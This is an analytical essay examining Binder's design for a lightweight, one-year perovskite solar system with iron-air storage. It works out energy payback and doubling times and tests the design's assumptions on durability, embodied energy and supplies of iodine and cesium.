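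An economy that doubles every few months gains little from the last 29 years of a generator's 30-year life. In June 2026 Binder published a solar power system design based on this idea, in which every part is as light as it can be while still working for one year.

### A solar system built to last one year

The panel is a plastic film weighing 100 g per square meter. A machine rolls it out on the ground and pins it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that here contain lead, tin, iodine and a little cesium. Perovskites absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometer thick captures about 99% of the light it can use. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs near-infrared. Thin coatings of aluminum oxide keep out moisture.

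At a sunny site, the film delivers 40 W per square meter averaged over day and night, with an assumed efficiency of 25% and a fifth of the output lost to dust, heat and wiring. Making the film takes 4.1 MJ per square meter, nearly half of it for the plastic.

Iron-air batteries store power for the night. Each battery starts as iron ore. Charging removes the oxygen by electrolysis, and discharging lets the iron rust again. Ore takes almost no energy to produce, so making a battery takes only 3.8 MJ per MJ of storage, compared with about 170 MJ for lithium batteries at the rate assumed earlier for a solar plant. However, iron-air batteries return only about 55% of the electricity put into them. The system needs 50% more film to make up for this and the losses in the line.

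A 500 kV direct-current line carries the power 1,000 km. It contains 2.9 kg of aluminum and 13 kg of steel per kilowatt, a little over half the aluminum and nearly three quarters of the steel in the present-day line described earlier.

| Part | Energy to build (GJ per kW delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km of line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
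| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Today's solar plant, with batteries and 100 km of line, takes about 34 GJ per kilowatt delivered, 38 times as much.

Aluminum smelting accounts for 3.0 days of the 10.4-day payback time in Binder's design, more than any other item. All the steel in the towers, battery coolers and staples adds about 2.3 days. Most of the aluminum goes into the power line, so the line's length affects the payback time more than the panels do. If the power is used next to the solar field, no line is needed and the payback time falls to 4.3 days.

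### Counting the factories

The growth formula from the section on payback time includes C, which represents the energy needed to build the factories. Binder estimated C at 154 days² by working out the materials for 36 kinds of plant. Smelting cells account for 46 of the 154. With T = 10.4 days, the formula gives:

λ · (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

λ = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) / (2 × 154) = 0.0536 per day

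The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0536, or 12.9 days. If the factories took no energy to build, it would be 7.2 days.

Binder then added delays, which lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Most of the energy for the grid is used only a day or two before the power starts to flow, and most factories take two to three weeks to build. Using the capital per unit of output in today's US industries, instead of the lighter plants, gives a doubling time of 32 days.

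These figures cover only the energy system. The whole economy would grow more slowly, since its doubling time in Binder's earlier model was five or six months even with free energy.

### Testing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. C stays at 154 days² except in the factory row. Heavier designs would also need more factories, so the doubling times for glass, coating and lithium are minimums.

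| Change to the design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 13 |
| Film lasts one month | 10.9 | 13 |
| Metals and plastics take today's average energy | 14 | 15 |
| Factories take four times as much energy to build | 10.4 | 21 |
| Coating takes as much energy as in silicon cell factories | 37 | 28 |
| Film sits between sheets of ordinary panel glass | 62 | 44 |
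| All energy spent six months ahead | 10.4 | 62 |
| Lithium batteries replace iron-air | 97 | 68 |

**Panel life.** Perovskites decay outdoors, but a short panel life barely slows a fleet's growth. If the fleet doubles every two weeks, only about a fifth of its panels are more than a month old. The same arithmetic applies to the battery catalyst, which researchers have demonstrated for only hundreds of hours. A short life matters more once growth stops. A fleet of constant size would use about 3% of its output to replace its panels every year, roughly the share today's plants need over 30 years, but about 8% if the film lasted only a month.

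Evidence on the lifetime of perovskite panels is mixed. *Quantifying Perovskite Solar Cell Degradation via Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the crystals routinely break down irreversibly after more than about 100 hours, but that early field trials have been stable. *LLM tools in the prediction of the stability of perovskite solar cells* (2025) reproduces measurements of two cells that spent 2021 to 2024 outdoors in Berlin. Those cells had a single perovskite layer, whereas the record 30.1% efficiency for two-layer cells was measured in the laboratory. According to *Lessons from Chalcopyrites for Scaling Thin Film Perovskite Photovoltaic Technology* (2025), most claims about lifetime rest on accelerated tests, and there are few field data.

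If plastic and a micrometer of aluminum oxide on each face can't keep moisture out, the cells may need glass. Today's panels contain nearly 10 kg of glass per square meter, and using that much would make the payback time six times as long. The need for glass would matter much more than the film's lifetime.

**Wind and dust.** A square meter of the film weighs about 1 newton, while a wind of 30 meters per second has a pressure of about 540 newtons per square meter, so the staples have to provide nearly all the force holding the film down. Using ten times as many would add only about half a day to the payback time. Farmers already cover fields with similar plastic film, but a tear in farm film doesn't break an electrical circuit. Dirt can also cause damage, because when part of a panel is shaded, the bright cells push current backward through the dark ones. *Degradation Dynamics of Perovskite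 Solar Cells Under Fixed Reverse Current Injection* (2026) found that the damage grows with the gap between the current the shaded cell produces and the current its neighbors push through it. Leaves and bird droppings on a film lying flat would shade cells in this way.

Binder calculated the energy to make the film from the mass of its thin layers, multiplying each material's thermodynamic minimum by a factor for a mature process. But coating machines use much of their energy on vacuum pumps and heaters, and that energy depends on the area coated. Turning silicon wafers into cells takes about 60 MJ per square meter today, 15 times what Binder allows for the whole film.

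Published life-cycle studies are even further from Binder's figure. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong et al., 2026) reviewed such studies and found a median energy payback time of 0.33 years for panels with two perovskite layers, compared with 1.5 years for silicon. Its energy figures imply roughly 2.3 GJ of primary energy per kilowatt of peak output, while Binder's film takes 0.016 GJ. Many of the studies describe laboratory methods that no factory would use, so the true value for a mature industry probably lies between the two. At 2.3 GJ, the energy payback time for the panels alone would be three to eight months in Binder's system, depending on how much of that energy was electricity.

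**Energy per tonne.** The design's embodied energy figures are too low to be primary energy. It uses 76 GJ per tonne for aluminum, when the average is 87 GJ of final energy and about 162 GJ of primary energy. Its 28 GJ per tonne for plastics must leave out the oil and gas that become part of the plastic. Binder notes that handbooks usually give primary energy, which would overstate the payback time here. With average final energy for the metals and 75 GJ per tonne for plastics, the payback time rises to 14 days, and steel overtakes aluminum as the largest item.

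The design's energy estimate uses 66 GJ per tonne for the converters' silicon switches, a ninth of the figure for a bare solar wafer. That is reasonable only if most of the switches' weight is copper and packaging. If they were entirely finished chips, made with even a tenth of TSMC's energy per kilogram, the payback time would roughly double.

**Factories and delays.** Binder used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to design the lightest plant for each process. The energy payback time is 16 days for Binder's smelting cell and about 33 days for the 450 kA cell described earlier, mainly because Binder's has 4 tonnes of aluminum conductors instead of 50. For today's US aluminum industry, it is 38 days. Doubling the energy in the smelting cells would add only a day to the doubling time, but similar errors in all 36 plants would matter. Construction time matters more, since the doubling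 time would stretch to two months if every part of the system were delayed by about as long as Tesla's Shanghai factory took to build.

### Iodine, cesium and waste

Binder also checked whether there is enough of each element. A system delivering 18 TW, about today's world energy use, would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine and 0.06 million tonnes of cesium. Known reserves are 6.3 million tonnes of iodine and at most 0.19 million tonnes of cesium. Binder concludes that the two elements become limits at around 100 TW, but this ignores replacement panels. With yearly replacement and no recycling, an 18 TW system would use up known iodine reserves in four years and cesium reserves in three.

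Mine output is a much tighter limit than reserves. Wagner, Suo and colleagues calculated in *The Resource Demand of Terawatt-Scale Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* (2023) that panels with 1 TW of peak output would need 36.5% of a year's iodine production and more than 11 years of cesium production. Delivering 18 TW day and night through Binder's system takes about 170 TW of peak output, which would need about 60 years of iodine production.

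Seawater contains far more iodine, but only about 0.06 g per tonne. Each kilowatt delivered needs about 90 g of iodine, the amount in 1,500 tonnes of seawater. Pumping that much water up 10 m would add about 1.7 days to the energy payback time, even if the pumps wasted no energy and the process captured all the iodine.

Wagner and colleagues think cesium production probably can't grow enough and urge researchers to develop stable perovskites without it. Manufacturers use cesium partly because it makes the crystals more stable, so leaving it out could shorten the film's life. Binder's design avoids another scarce metal, indium, by using zinc oxide for the transparent electrode. With the usual indium electrodes, panels with 1 TW of peak output would need more than four years of world indium production, according to both reviews.

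The 18 TW system would cover about 680,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Texas, and replacing its film every year would produce 68 million tonnes of waste annually, including 1.1 million tonnes of lead. Sekkat and colleagues expect silicon panels to produce 160 million tonnes of waste in total by 2050. Mild solvents can dissolve the perovskite layers, which should make them easier to recycle than silicon. But the lead and tin salts dissolve in the same solvents, and nobody has yet made new two-layer perovskite panels entirely from old ones.

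### How fast real panels have become lighter

Making solar panels took about 16 g of silicon per watt in the early 2000s and takes a little under 2 g now, because wafers became thinner, saws wasted less and cells became more efficient. Higher efficiency has cut the panels' total weight per watt by only about two fifths, to 54 g, because a square meter of panel still weighs about as much as it did then. Binder's film would weigh 0.4 g per watt.

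Continuing past progress would not close that gap. Louwen and colleagues found an energy saving of 12 to 13% with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, going from today's 13 months to 10.4 days would take about 27 more doublings, and the Earth would run out of room for panels long before then. The industry has had little reason to try a different design because customers also pay for land and installation and want panels that last for decades.

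A reader commenting on Forethought's note on the industrial explosion argued that a solar-powered factory could not copy itself faster than the energy payback time of present panels, one to four years, and would need at least several years once storage and the factory itself were included. The growth formula actually allows doubling in 0.69 of a payback time. Others replied that physics doesn't require a payback time of a year, that duckweed doubles in days, and that thin film would save most of the energy now used for glass. The reader largely agreed, but expected fragility to set the limit, since a panel that can't survive a windstorm is useless.

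### Physics, engineering and guesswork

Physics determines how thick the light-absorbing layers must be, how much metal a power line needs for a given distance and loss, how long the night lasts, and the minimum energy needed to make the materials. If every material were made with its thermodynamic minimum energy, Binder's system with storage and 1,000 km of line would have an energy payback time of 3.4 days. The one-year payback time of today's panels is therefore a result of design.

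Most of the design's weight is in ordinary products. The towers, conductors and plastic film need no new science, and the line resembles existing ones. Keeping moisture out of a thin film for a season and making an iron-air battery's catalyst last are engineering problems. There is some promising evidence that they can be solved, but no full-size demonstration.

The energy for coating the film, the weight of the factories and the weeks allowed for building them are guesses, and the result is most sensitive to the coating energy and the construction time. A ten-day payback time requires nearly all the assumptions to hold. Judging by the table, it would rise to one to three months if one of the larger assumptions failed, which is still four to thirteen times shorter than for today's solar plant with batteries and a power line.
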